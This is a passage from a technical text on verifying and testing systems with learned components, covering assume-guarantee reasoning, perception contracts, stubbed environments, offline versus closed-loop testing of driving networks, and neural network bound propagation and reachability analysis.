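A finer grid reduces the rounding but takes longer to compute. Going from 51 to 101 positions raised the computing time from 2.9 to 82 seconds, even though the state had only two quantities and the heading was still divided into three. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping the network's outputs by the decisions that depend on them. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) replaces components that have infinitely many states with simplified versions and refines these as needed.

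### Learning the assumption by queries

Computing the weakest assumption produces nothing if it runs out of memory. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) describes a method that builds the assumption gradually instead. The assumption is learned, but the components in the study are conventional software.

They use L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown finite automaton by asking two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular trace belongs to the weakest assumption. To answer it, a program simulates the trace on the known component M₁ and reports whether P can fail. Once L* has enough answers, it proposes a whole candidate assumption A_i, which a model checker tests in two stages:

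1. Does M₁ satisfy P under A_i? If not, A_i is too weak, and the violating trace goes back to L*.
2. Does the other component M₂ satisfy A_i? If so, the proof is complete. If not, the model checker replays the offending trace on M₁. If P fails, the system has a real fault. If P holds, A_i was stronger than necessary, and L* weakens it.

Each candidate has more states than the one before, so if the weakest assumption has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 incorrect candidates. The procedure often ends earlier, because an assumption stronger than the weakest one may be enough for the proof.

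On the rover software, the procedure found a violation at the fourth candidate. Its largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of the combined system. However, the whole procedure took 8.6 seconds, while the direct check took 0.5. The method saves memory, which matters when the combined system is too large to fit in memory, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to save time.

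For a large network, the second stage is the obstacle because it requires model checking M₂. Cobleigh and colleagues note that a systematic test suite can replace this stage. The suite compares the candidate assumption with the behaviour of M₁, so L* can find the weakest assumption without any knowledge of M₂. Assumptions obtained from models can also be used later in development. In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh derive assumptions from design models of the rover software and use them to check the Java code piece by piece.

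### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, avoid the grid by starting from an invariant, a condition Inv that holds at the start and that every step preserves. They first prove the system safe with perfect perception, using Inv. A perception contract PC is then a relation between the true values p and the estimates q such that

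PC(p, q) ∧ Inv ∧ (the controller acts on q) ⇒ Inv′,

where Inv′ is the invariant after the controller has acted. If the real perception system satisfies PC in every state that the system reaches, and the environment model covers everything the real environment can do, the system is safe. The researchers accept that nobody can prove the first condition for camera images, and propose extensive testing where other instruments can measure the true state.

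Their main example is an electric car that has to stay in a lane 4 m wide. Let y be its true distance from the centre of the lane in metres, θ its true heading in radians, and V = √(y² + θ²). A strict invariant would require that V never rises. Near the centre, though, even a tiny error can place the car on the wrong side of the line, so that the controller steers away from the centre and V rises. The relaxed invariant lets V rise as long as it stays below a threshold ρ:

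V(next) ≤ max(V(now), ρ).

With ρ = 1, a car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre, heading within 15 degrees of straight ahead, has V of at most 1.23. It therefore stays within 1.23 m of the centre, inside the lane boundary at 2 m. An invariant needs this kind of slack, or no realistic perception system can meet the resulting contract.

A learning loop constructs the contract. The researchers run the network on images with known true states and keep the pairs (p, q) that preserve the invariant. A decision-tree learner proposes a contract that admits all of these pairs. An optimisation solver, Gurobi, then searches for a pair that the contract admits but that breaks the invariant. Any such pair goes back to the learner as a negative example, and the loop repeats. One resulting contract, where d and ψ are the estimated distance and heading, is: if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859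 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132. An engineer seems unlikely to have written this contract unaided.

Such a contract depends on both the network and the rest of the system, because it has to admit the safe estimates that the network made on the sample images. Black-box access is enough to collect these estimates. The contract may be stricter than the weakest condition, which might be too complicated to express in the chosen logic. In the proof step, Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns pairs that the contract already excludes. When it returns only such pairs, Astorga and colleagues treat the contract as safe, but acknowledge that this is technically not a proof.

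The contracts can also help to identify the conditions in which a system should not operate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, apply them to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and their method can find hazardous conditions such as a low sun. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the idea from invariants to stability, so that the contract helps to define the range of lighting and weather in which a vision-based system still converges to its target. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses the contract in reverse, to infer which true states could have produced a doubtful estimate.

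### Turning the method round for a learned controller

When the controller is the learned part, the model must contain everything else: the plant, the sensors with their errors and delays, and the other agents. If perception is also learned, something like a perception contract must represent it. The visible signals are the observations and the commands. The error now propagates backwards through disturbances and sensor readings, which the controller cannot choose, and stops at the commands.

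For example, removing the controller from the TaxiNet model and keeping only the dynamics gives the following specification for a replacement controller that receives the true state.

| Position | Heading | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any |
| Centre | Left | Straight, right turn |
| Centre | Right | Straight, left turn |
| Left | Straight | Straight, right turn |
| Left | Left | Right turn |
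| Right | Straight | Straight, left turn |
| Right | Right | Left turn |

The local specifications for perception follow from the same table, since an estimate is acceptable exactly when the original controller responds to it with a permitted command.

Every row of this table permits at least one command. Other systems have states where no error has occurred yet but every command leads to one, such as when a car travelling at 20 m/s is 20 m from an obstacle and needs 25 m to stop. A controller has to send some command at each step, so the algorithm should count such a state as an error too and continue backwards from there. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe their assumption as encoding all the winning strategies in a game against the system. For a controller, these are all the ways to avoid states from which an error is inevitable.

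For the braking example, this gives a looser specification than the 29 m contract. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 m to stop, it covers up to 1 m before the next reading, and its estimate may be 2 m too high. The controller can therefore safely wait while the estimate is above 9.25 m. This holds only if the car does not speed up when nobody brakes, a condition the earlier brake contract did not include. Without this condition, the model produces a stricter specification than the real car requires, but including it when it is false makes the specification unsafe.

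The weakest specification also depends on the history of readings. At 20 m/s, an estimate of 28 m would normally require full braking. But if the previous estimate was 33 m, the true distance was at least 31 m at that step and is at least 29 m now. The controller can wait one more step, after which at least 27 m remain for a stop that takes 25 m. A fixed threshold gives up this small amount of freedom, but that seems reasonable because it is easier to state and to test.

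*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) starts from a controller model that permits a range of accelerations and already has a safety proof. The car's neural network has three outputs, and the largest one selects braking, constant speed or acceleration. The paper defines a second controller model that makes this selection and then applies the first model's safety checks. It proves that the second model refines the first, meaning that the original proof covers every move the second model allows. The conditions on the car's acceleration thereby become conditions on the network's three outputs.

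*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) likewise starts from the property the system should have and derives a specification ψ for the network. A specialised solver then checks that the network satisfies ψ, and a proof assistant checks that the system is safe if the network does. ψ is written once, in a language called Vehicle, and the same text is used for both checks and compiled into a loss function for training. This reduces the risk that engineers train for, verify and reason about slightly different requirements.

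Often the specification already exists, perhaps because a regulator or a customer wrote it, and the task is to find out whether it is strong enough. The first stage of the test by Cobleigh and colleagues does this. The engineer replaces the controller with a stub that may send any command the specification allows, then checks whether the system can reach the error state. If it can, the check produces a trace in which the stub obeys the specification and the system still fails. For the 10 m braking threshold discussed earlier, the trace would show a car that brakes exactly as required and hits the obstacle. The check doesn't need the controller, so the engineer can run it before any training.

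If the rest of the system exists only as a simulator that nobody can analyse, the same stand-in still works for falsification. A search tries the worst commands the specification permits and looks for a crash. A crash shows that the specification is too weak or the simulator is wrong. If the search finds no crash, the specification may still be too weak.

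## Building the stubbed environment

A controller can't run by itself because it needs new readings at every step and something to receive its commands. Software engineers call such a component open, and they close it with the drivers and stubs introduced earlier. Tkachuk's *OCSEGen* describes a program that generates both for Java code. The program finds every point where other code can call the unit and every point where the unit calls other code. These points determine the environment's interface, but its behaviour has to come from a written specification or an analysis of the real code.

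In one of Tkachuk's examples, the unit keeps its list of registered watchers in a separate buffer. The buffer marks a watcher as registered unless it is already on the list. The generated stub has no list, so it either marks the watcher or does nothing, and the model checker explores both cases. The stub can therefore do everything to the watcher that the buffer can do when registering it. An empty stub, which is the program's default, would never mark a watcher, so a check could miss an error that arises only after registration.

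The braking controller needs only one stub, which receives each brake command and produces the next distance estimate and speed reading. The stub can be anything from a random-number generator to a detailed vehicle simulator, and this choice determines what a passed or failed check means.

### The soundness condition

Suppose the controller has run for some number of steps, and let h be the history of readings and commands so far. Write E(h) for the set of readings that the real environment might produce next, and S(h) for the set that the stub might produce next. The stub is sound if

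E(h) ⊆ S(h)

for every history h that can arise when the controller runs in the real environment. If the controller satisfies a safety property in every run that a sound stub allows, it also satisfies the property in the real environment.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Before the first step there is nothing to show. Suppose the first k steps of a real run could also have happened with the stub. The next readings lie in E(h), and therefore in S(h), so the stub can produce them too. Given the same inputs, the controller can respond in the same way, so the first k + 1 steps could also have happened with the stub. If the controller violated the property in the real environment, the violation would show in a finite run, because this is a safety property. That run could also have happened with the stub, which contradicts the controller having passed the check with the stub.

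If the property concerns a value the controller never sees, such as the true distance, the stub also has to produce that value, and the histories have to include it.

The condition cannot be weaker unless the tester knows something about the controller. If the stub omits a reading that the real environment can produce, a controller that fails only on that reading passes every check. A network that learned to drive in the same stub could easily be such a controller, because its training never included that reading.

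Păsăreanu and colleagues note in their 1999 study of software units that a property that holds for all runs of a unit carries over to any system that contains the unit. This does not extend to claims that something is possible. "The car can reach its destination" means that some run reaches it, and even a sound stub may allow such a run when the real environment does not.

The braking example shows how an unsound stub produces a wrong pass. Suppose a controller brakes fully once the estimate is 28 m or less, and the stub's estimates are wrong by at most 1 m. Whenever the controller does not brake, the obstacle is more than 27 m away. The car covers 2 m before the next reading, which leaves more than the 25 m it needs to stop. The controller therefore passes in every run the stub allows, and a proof of this would be correct.

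The real sensor can be wrong by 2 m. As in the earlier calculation for a 28 m threshold, the car may then have only 24 m left for a stop that takes 25 m, in which case it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. More runs with the same stub would not reveal this, because the stub's error never exceeds 1 m. Comparing the stub with the sensor's contract would show that the contract allows an error of 2 m.

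A stub that allows too much causes false alarms. With a sensor error of 3 m, even the safe 29 m threshold fails the check, because the car may have only 24 m left when it starts to brake. Tkachuk describes the same trade-off for software: an environment has to be general enough to uncover errors but restrictive enough for the analysis to finish.

### Stubs that allow anything, and stubs built from the contract

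The most general stub may produce any reading at any time. For software, Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe it as an environment that can invoke any action of the interface in any order and refuse any service the component requests. This stub is sound whatever the real environment does, so a pass means that the property holds wherever the component is installed. In the 1999 study, Păsăreanu and colleagues needed assumptions for only 18 of 39 properties, so such passes are not rare for conventional software.

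A failure is much less conclusive, because the failing run may be impossible in practice. One system in that study was a simulated gas station. If customer 2 prepaid while customer 1 was using the pump, the pump had to serve customer 2 next. The check of this property failed because the most general environment let customer 1 prepay again while still pumping and so keep the pump forever. Once the researchers assumed that customers do not do this, the property held.

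The braking controller would fail many checks in the most general stub. The distance could keep shrinking even under full braking, because the stub's outputs need not depend on the commands. The controller could still pass a check that its command always lies between no braking and full braking, and many networks satisfy such a limit by construction.

A stub built from the contract allows all and only the readings that keep the assumption true. In the braking example, it picks a speed between 0 and 20 m/s and a first estimate above 29 m. Each later estimate is at most 6 m below or 4 m above the one before. If the controller passes every run of this stub, it satisfies its contract, and the result holds for any environment that satisfies the assumption.

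A failure violates the contract, even if it might never occur in the assembled system. For example, the stub can lower the estimate by 6 m ten times in a row, a total of 60 m in one second, but a real car travelling at 20 m/s or less covers at most 20 m in that time. If the controller fails only on such a sequence, the engineers can retrain it or add a limit on longer sequences to the assumption.

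An engineer can impose an assumption by building it into the stub, or by keeping the most general stub and checking the formula "if A, then G". The two methods are logically equivalent for safety assumptions, but they can differ in the time and memory they need. For the gas station with four customers, a model checker took 5,605 seconds and 268 megabytes with the formula, compared with 607 seconds and 101 megabytes with the built-in assumption. Building in a liveness assumption is less exact, because the generated environment also contains runs that violate the assumption, and these can cause false alarms.

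In random testing, the difference is far larger. If each distance estimate is a random number between 0 and 100 m, it falls within the permitted range of the previous one at most 10% of the time. At most one run in ten billion would satisfy the assumption for ten consecutive changes, and the other runs would be almost useless for testing the contract. Testers should therefore build the assumption into the stub.

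A contract stub also tests the component on inputs that its current neighbours never send, which matters when someone replaces a neighbour. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* (Van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans, 2023) cites the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused a well-tested subsystem that had undocumented requirements for its surroundings, and the new rocket did not meet them.

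### Simulators and error models

A probabilistic simulator assigns probabilities to what happens next. In Scenic, the language behind the ScenicProver framework of Vin and colleagues, a tester writes a short program describing a distribution over scenes and behaviours, such as where the other cars start and when they brake. The simulator draws runs from this distribution. If none of them fails, the tester can bound the failure probability under that distribution. A failed run is a concrete trace to replay and inspect, and it is a real fault if the simulator is accurate.

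Soundness is not enough for random tests, because a sound simulator may hardly ever produce the dangerous readings. With the 28 m threshold controller again, suppose the car starts at a random distance well beyond 28 m. If the sensor error at each step is equally likely to be anything between −2 and 2 m, the car hits the obstacle in one run out of 24. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, cut off at 2 m, the car hits it in about one run out of 500. Both simulators can produce every error that the real sensor can make. A hundred runs would miss the fault about 1% of the time with the even distribution, but about 82% of the time with the bell curve.

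If the controller relies on a perception network, a simulator has to render images for it, which adds computation. Testers can leave out both the images and the network. The stub then computes the true distance and adds an error from a model of the network's mistakes. This works only if the controller takes estimates as its input. A network that maps images straight to steering commands has no intermediate estimate to which the stub could add the error.

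Such a model could use the error rates from the TaxiNet study described earlier, but single-image rates don't show how errors follow one another. Suppose a camera system misses the obstacle in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the system misses it in five particular images in a row once in 100,000 approaches. If glare from low sun causes the misses, they last as long as the glare does, and the system could miss the obstacle in all five images in nearly 10% of approaches. The car covers 10 m during those five images, which is enough to cause a crash. Both models fit the same single-image data, and only recordings of whole sequences can distinguish them.

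If the system passes with an error model, it tolerates the errors in that model. This result applies to the real perception network only if the network makes no other errors. For a claim about probability, the network must make errors no more often, and in no worse combinations, than the model does. A failure shows a pattern of errors that the controller cannot handle, and the next step is to find out whether the network ever produces it. The perception contracts of Astorga and colleagues can serve as an error model without probabilities, with the stub picking any estimate that the contract permits for the true state.

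### Recorded data and the missing feedback

The weakest stub plays back a recording, so each reading is fixed in advance, whatever the controller commands.

Suppose a human driver at 20 m/s begins to brake gently, at 4 m/s², when the obstacle is 60 m away. The car stops 10 m short of it. If a tester plays the recorded readings to a controller that never brakes, they still show a car that slows down and stops, because they reflect the driver's commands rather than the controller's. The recording also omits the difficult situation, in which the car is close to the obstacle at full speed. By the time the obstacle is 29 m away, the recorded car has slowed to about 12 m/s.

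This test can still expose the faulty controller if the tester checks the contract instead of looking for a crash. The recorded readings satisfy the contract's assumption, and the contract requires full braking from the first estimate of 29 m or less, so the controller violates it by failing to brake. A pass shows only that the controller responded correctly to those readings.

Playback works best when the recording comes from the component under test, because the recorded readings are then responses to its own commands. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages between the modules of a driving system during full simulations, reconstructs the planning module's inputs from them, and runs that module alone. The replays deterministically detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. If a developer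 changes the planner so that it turns earlier, the recorded inputs no longer match its behaviour. The replay can show that the planner now acts differently, but a new simulation is needed to check whether it avoids the collision.

### Offline and closed-loop tests of driving networks

According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), developers usually test the driving network alone early in development, then test the whole driving system, mostly in simulation. The offline test of the network alone compares its predictions with the correct answers on a fixed set of images. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls this test ineffective for driving networks in production, because small individual errors can lead to a failure through a chain of events that can't be identified from the average error.

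Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. They tested Autumn and Chauffeur, two public networks that steer a car from camera images, on 50 random scenarios in a commercial driving simulator. The tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every disagreement, the network passed the offline test and failed the closed-loop test.

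In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) extended their study to a third network, Komanda, and 90 scenarios. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as weather, road shape and speed, and chose the 90 so that every pair of attribute values occurs at least once. The network steered in the closed-loop test, while in the offline test the simulator steered along the road and the network only predicted the steering angle for each image.

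A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and in the closed loop if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane's centre. The researchers matched the two limits by calculating that a car travelling at 30 km/h with a steady error of 2.5 degrees moves about 1 m off centre in 2.7 seconds. The 90 scenarios divided as follows.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed closed loop | Failed offline, passed closed loop | Failed both |
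|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The verdicts therefore differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios. In the two cases where a network failed only offline, it was close to both limits. The researchers found that the car stayed in the safe zone in those cases only because the road was short. In one typical disagreement, the steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre because small errors accumulated.

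The average size of the steering errors does not show how they accumulate. By the researchers' conversion, a steady error of 1 degree to the left takes the car 1 m off centre in about 7 seconds. Errors that alternate between 1 degree left and 1 degree right have the same average size but largely cancel. A good network can also detect that the car has drifted and steer it back, which an offline test cannot show either.

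The researchers then looked for conditions where the less demanding offline test could replace the closed-loop test. They ran more than 700 scenarios in total, over about 350 hours of simulation, and used a rule-learning program to predict from the attributes when the two verdicts would agree. The best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time, and the rules differed from network to network. They concluded that offline results could not reduce the amount of closed-loop testing.

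These networks drove badly in the simulator, failing 224 of 270 closed-loop runs (83%). They failed 150 of the 194 runs that they had passed offline (77%), so an offline pass was very weak evidence of safe driving. An offline failure looks far more reliable, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline also failed in the closed loop, but most runs failed there whatever the offline result. A better network might recover from more of its errors, so more of its offline failures might be harmless. All three networks had also trained on one real video and then drove using simulated images, although the researchers first checked that their average prediction errors were similar on comparable real and simulated images.

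Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) replicated and extended the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, after reconsidering several assumptions that they saw as threats to its validity.

The experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues are strong evidence against using average prediction error as a controller's specification, but weaker evidence against testing a controller alone. The 29 m braking contract also checks each command separately, but its derivation accounts for how each command changes the next distance. None of the three steering networks had such a contract. Even with one, recorded images would omit positions that the network reaches only through its own mistakes, so the test would need a stub to generate those positions.

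### Assume-guarantee testing

A contract stub tests one component. In *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu combine the traces of separately tested components to draw conclusions about the system. They start from a design in which component C₁ satisfies the system property P under an assumption A, and component C₂ satisfies A. They then test the finished code against the same two conditions.

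1. Run C₁ in a stub that allows everything A allows, and collect a set of traces T₁.
2. Run C₂ in the most general stub, and collect a set of traces T₂.
3. Check every trace in T₁ against P and every trace in T₂ against A.

If all the checks succeed, the basic proof rule implies that every way of combining a trace from T₁ with one from T₂ satisfies P. One pair of traces can cover several system runs, because events in different components may happen in different orders. In a small example, P requires a channel to receive a message before it sends one. Checking one trace per component covers four orderings and finds a fault. Someone testing the assembled channel might see only two correct orderings, the first of which already executes every part of the code.

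The researchers tried this on the 35,000 lines of C++ that control K9, an experimental planetary rover. They split the software's threads into two components. Each stub was a thread that ran the design-level assumption as a state machine, repeatedly choosing a random event that the current state permitted. It also answered the component's calls, using dummy values for arguments that did not matter. Other stubs replaced the rover's hardware. A model checker generated hundreds of input plans from the grammar of the planning language, and a monitoring program checked the traces.

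P required that the condition checker thread not add events to a queue unless the main thread had sent it conditions to check. A required that it set a flag to 1 before adding an event. The condition checker violated A when a plan contained an empty condition, because it added an event immediately and never set the flag.

This did not violate P, so checking P on the whole system would not have revealed it. The researchers treated it as a mismatch between design and code and corrected it. It could be called an early warning or a false alarm, depending on the assumption. A component that breaks its assumption removes the basis of the safety argument, but the system may still be safe for another reason. Blundell and colleagues report one such discovery for one property and acknowledge that the method's benefits are hard to quantify.

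The main weakness is that two traces may be incompatible. If C₁'s and C₂'s traces begin with calls to different functions, no system run contains both, so their combination is empty and satisfies P trivially. Blundell and colleagues suggest using the design models to choose traces that share the same sequences of events. They also propose avoiding the problem by recording a run of the assembled system, splitting it into one trace per component and checking each trace. These traces are compatible because they come from the same run, and checking them can reveal that the same events in a different order would cause a failure, even if the recorded run was correct.

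### Components that pass their tests and do not fit together

A component can pass every test of its own specification and still fail in the system because the specification omits something that a neighbouring component does. Research on model-based testing, in which a program generates tests from a specification, describes this problem precisely.

A common definition of a correct implementation is a relation called uioco. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if, for every sequence σ of inputs and outputs in which s defines each input where it arrives,

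out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

Here "out" is the set of outputs that can come next, and silence counts as an output. After any input sequence that the specification covers, the implementation must produce only outputs that the specification allows. After an input it does not cover, the implementation may do anything. The definition uses only inputs and outputs, so it suits black-box testing.

Van Cuyck and colleagues use an automatic parking system to show that components that each conform to their specifications can form a system that does not conform. A sensor sends either "safe" or "beep", and a parking unit moves the car after "safe" and stops it after "beep". The unit's specification does not define what happens if a beep arrives after "safe". The sensor's specification allows such a beep, because an obstacle can appear late. A parking unit that ignores the late beep therefore conforms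 to its specification, as does the sensor, but the combined system keeps parking while a person walks behind the car.

The usual way of combining two specifications includes a shared signal only where both include it. The late beep is missing from the parking unit's specification at that point, so it is also missing from the combined one. The combined implementation does beep, so it does not conform even though both of its parts do. A tester would receive several reports of unexpected outputs from this system. Most concern harmless gaps in the specifications, which makes the report about the ignored obstacle hard to pick out.

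The repair is a condition on the two specifications, which van Cuyck and colleagues call mutual acceptance. Suppose the specifications s and e, running together on inputs that they define, can reach the states s′ and e′. Then every signal that e can send to s in state e′ must be an input that s defines in state s′:

out(e′) ∩ I_s ⊆ in(s′),

where I_s is the set of inputs of s and in(s′) is the set that it defines in state s′. The same must hold with the roles of s and e exchanged. Van Cuyck and colleagues prove that if two specifications accept each other and each implementation conforms to its own, the combined implementation conforms to the combined specification.

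In the parking system, the condition fails on the sequence "safe, obstacle", after which the sensor can beep and the parking unit has no defined response. The engineer has to choose one, because a program could fill the gap by specifying that the unit ignores the signal, which would satisfy mutual acceptance but make the dangerous behaviour correct under the specification. Once the engineer specifies that the car must stop, the parking unit that ignores late beeps fails its own test before anyone connects it to a sensor.

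*Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2014) instead restricts the combined specification, using ioco, an older version of the relation. In its example, the front panel of a vending machine forwards tea orders to a drink maker whose specification never mentions tea, so a drink maker that responds with coffee conforms. The method removes from the combined specification every customer input that can lead to such a mismatch, which here means ordering tea. Component tests are enough for the remaining inputs, but the removed inputs need integration tests or better specifications.

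A third option is to have each specification allow any behavior after an undefined input. This preserves conformance, but Daca and colleagues object that it hides the mismatch. It also enlarges the front panel's specification from 9 transitions to 55. Contracts of the form (A, G) are similar, since they let an implementation do anything once the assumption A fails. But with these contracts the refinement check exposes the mismatch, because the combined contract does not guarantee that the car stops for a person.

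### Where a learned controller breaks the premises

The theorem of van Cuyck and colleagues requires the implementation to accept every input at any time. A neural network usually meets this premise because it computes some command for any numbers it receives, but the other premises are harder to meet.

The theory describes signals as a countable set of labels, such as "safe" and "beep". A distance in metres is continuous, and although a computer stores it with finite precision, two 32-bit readings have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations at each step. Van Cuyck and colleagues leave extending the theory to numerical data for future work, along with an algorithm for checking mutual acceptance.

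The theorem also assumes that each component conforms after every sequence its specification covers. With three signals there are 59,049 sequences of length ten, and a tester can try them all. Nobody can do this for the braking controller. Correct commands at 29 m and 28 m do not guarantee a correct command at 28.5 m, because a network's output can change sharply between nearby inputs. Covering the untested runs requires either an analysis of the network's weights or a statistical claim about those runs.

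Assume-guarantee testing has a similar difficulty with continuous values. A trace of the controller fits a trace of the car only if the readings and commands are identical at every step. Two separate test campaigns will almost never produce a matching pair, so checking individual traces yields no conclusion about the assembled system. The recorded-run version still works, but it has few alternative orderings to predict in a loop where all signals pass at fixed times.

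Finally, the assembled system has to connect the components exactly as the specifications describe. A stub may respond instantly, but a real network takes time to process an image, and the brakes take time to respond. A delay of one step raises the safe braking threshold from 29 m to 31 m. A tester who uses an instant stub will miss this problem unless the contracts specify the delay.

The idea behind mutual acceptance still applies to continuous signals, because it compares specifications and does not involve the controller. In the braking example, the engineer checks that the controller's assumption covers every reading that the sensors and the car can produce. The 6 m and 4 m limits in that assumption came from the sensors' and the car's contracts, so they pass this check.

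## Checking a controller whose network can be analysed

An analyst who has a network's weights can calculate bounds on its output for a range of inputs at once. Checking a controller against its contract calls for such bounds because the contract covers ranges of inputs, such as every estimate of 29 m or less in the braking contract.

### Bound propagation on two neurons

Suppose the braking controller is a network with two neurons that reads only the distance estimate e. Each neuron computes a weighted input and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. The brake command u is the difference between the two neurons:

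z₁ = (33 − e)/4, z₂ = (29 − e)/4,

u = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

At 29 m or less, neither input is negative and their difference is 1, which means full braking. Between 29 m and 33 m the command falls steadily from 1 to 0, and beyond 33 m it stays at 0. A separate latch keeps the brakes on once the network has commanded full braking. The network's behaviour is easy to see from the formula, but a verifier needs a mechanical procedure that also works for thousands of neurons.

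The brakes' contract assumes that a valid command arrives at every step, so u must lie between 0 and 1. The task is to prove this for every estimate from 25 m to 37 m.

The simplest method propagates ranges through the network. Over these estimates, z₁ runs from −1 to 2 and z₂ from −2 to 1. After the ReLU, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This guarantee is correct, but the range is too wide to prove anything useful because it combines the largest value of one neuron with the smallest value of the other, and these occur at different estimates.

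Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping every quantity as a function of the input. ReLU has a bend at zero, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. If z runs from l < 0 to r > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. To bound u from below, the verifier uses the lower line for the first neuron, here with α = 1/3, and the upper line for the second. Since z₁ = z₂ + 1, the input cancels:

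u ≥ z₁/3 − (z₂ + 2)/3 = −1/3.

Swapping the roles of the lines, with α = 2/3, gives

u ≤ 2(z₁ + 1)/3 − 2z₂/3 = 4/3.

The range from −1/3 to 4/3 is tighter but still inconclusive, so the verifier splits the estimates at 31 m. From 25 m to 31 m, the first neuron's input stays positive, so only the second neuron needs approximating, and the command lies between 0.5 and 1. From 31 m to 37 m, the second neuron outputs exactly 0, and the command lies between 0 and 0.5. This proves that the command u always lies between 0 and 1.

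Splitting alone would not have made the simpler method work. On any piece of width w below 29 m, it returns a range from 1 − w/4 to 1 + w/4, and the upper end exceeds 1 however narrow the piece is.

The full-braking requirement needs no split. For estimates from 0 to 29 m, neither neuron's input is negative, so linear propagation returns exactly 1. The simpler method returns the range −6.25 to 8.25.

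*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, checks a specification. The verifier first searches for a violation by following the specification's gradient. If it finds none, it runs one pass of linear propagation, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. It then splits whatever remains unproved and processes tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. One of its rules splits the input for which the slope of the bound times the width of the input's range is largest. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

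Every one of these steps uses the weights, so someone who can only run the controller cannot take them.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but more than a million for one with twenty. Checking large networks with many inputs is therefore practical only when the ranges are narrow enough for a few splits to suffice.

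The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers had to change how they judge counterexamples because of this difference. They now run each one in a fixed software environment, but acknowledge that verdicts in borderline cases can still change with the numerical details. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving the contract with a small margin.

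### Closed-loop reachability

Reachability analysis uses bounds on the controller's commands to bound where the car can go over several steps. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the commands over that set, and feeds them through a model of the plant to enclose the possible next states. Repeating this gives an enclosure for every step. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps analysed.

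The difficulty is that each enclosure is somewhat too large and becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, each command u moves it sideways to x + u, and the network computes u = −x/2. The real distance then halves at every step, so a car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 1 mm after ten steps.

An analysis that keeps only ranges discards the dependence of u on x. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The enclosure grows by half at every step and reaches almost 58 m in each direction after ten steps. The enclosure includes cases where the car is on the right and the controller steers further right, which never happens.

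Keeping u as a function of x removes these cases. Suppose the network only approximates −x/2 and linear bounds place its command within 0.1 of that value. A car within r metres of the centre is then within r/2 + 0.1 metres after one step. An enclosure that starts at 1 m shrinks to 0.6 m, then 0.4 m, and approaches 0.2 m.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) applies this idea to robots whose motion follows nonlinear differential equations. At each control step, its program DiffReach encloses the network's commands between linear bounds. It then holds the command fixed and propagates the motion in shorter steps. The enclosures are Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Earlier tools used similar parts but passed plain ranges between them, which discards the relation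 between state and command.

The largest test covers six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. That is a large number of variables for such an analysis, but the flight lasts only two seconds. The computed enclosure of the motion was on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the region reached by 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling misses some reachable states, so the true excess is probably smaller. The calculation took about 0.2 seconds.

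Longer horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended a test of a neural quadrotor controller to five times its original length, 42% of the trajectories ended with enclosures of infinite size. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced this to 24%. They also trained networks with a penalty on the size of the enclosure, which is possible only for someone who controls the training. The penalty made the enclosures much tighter but the networks slightly less accurate.

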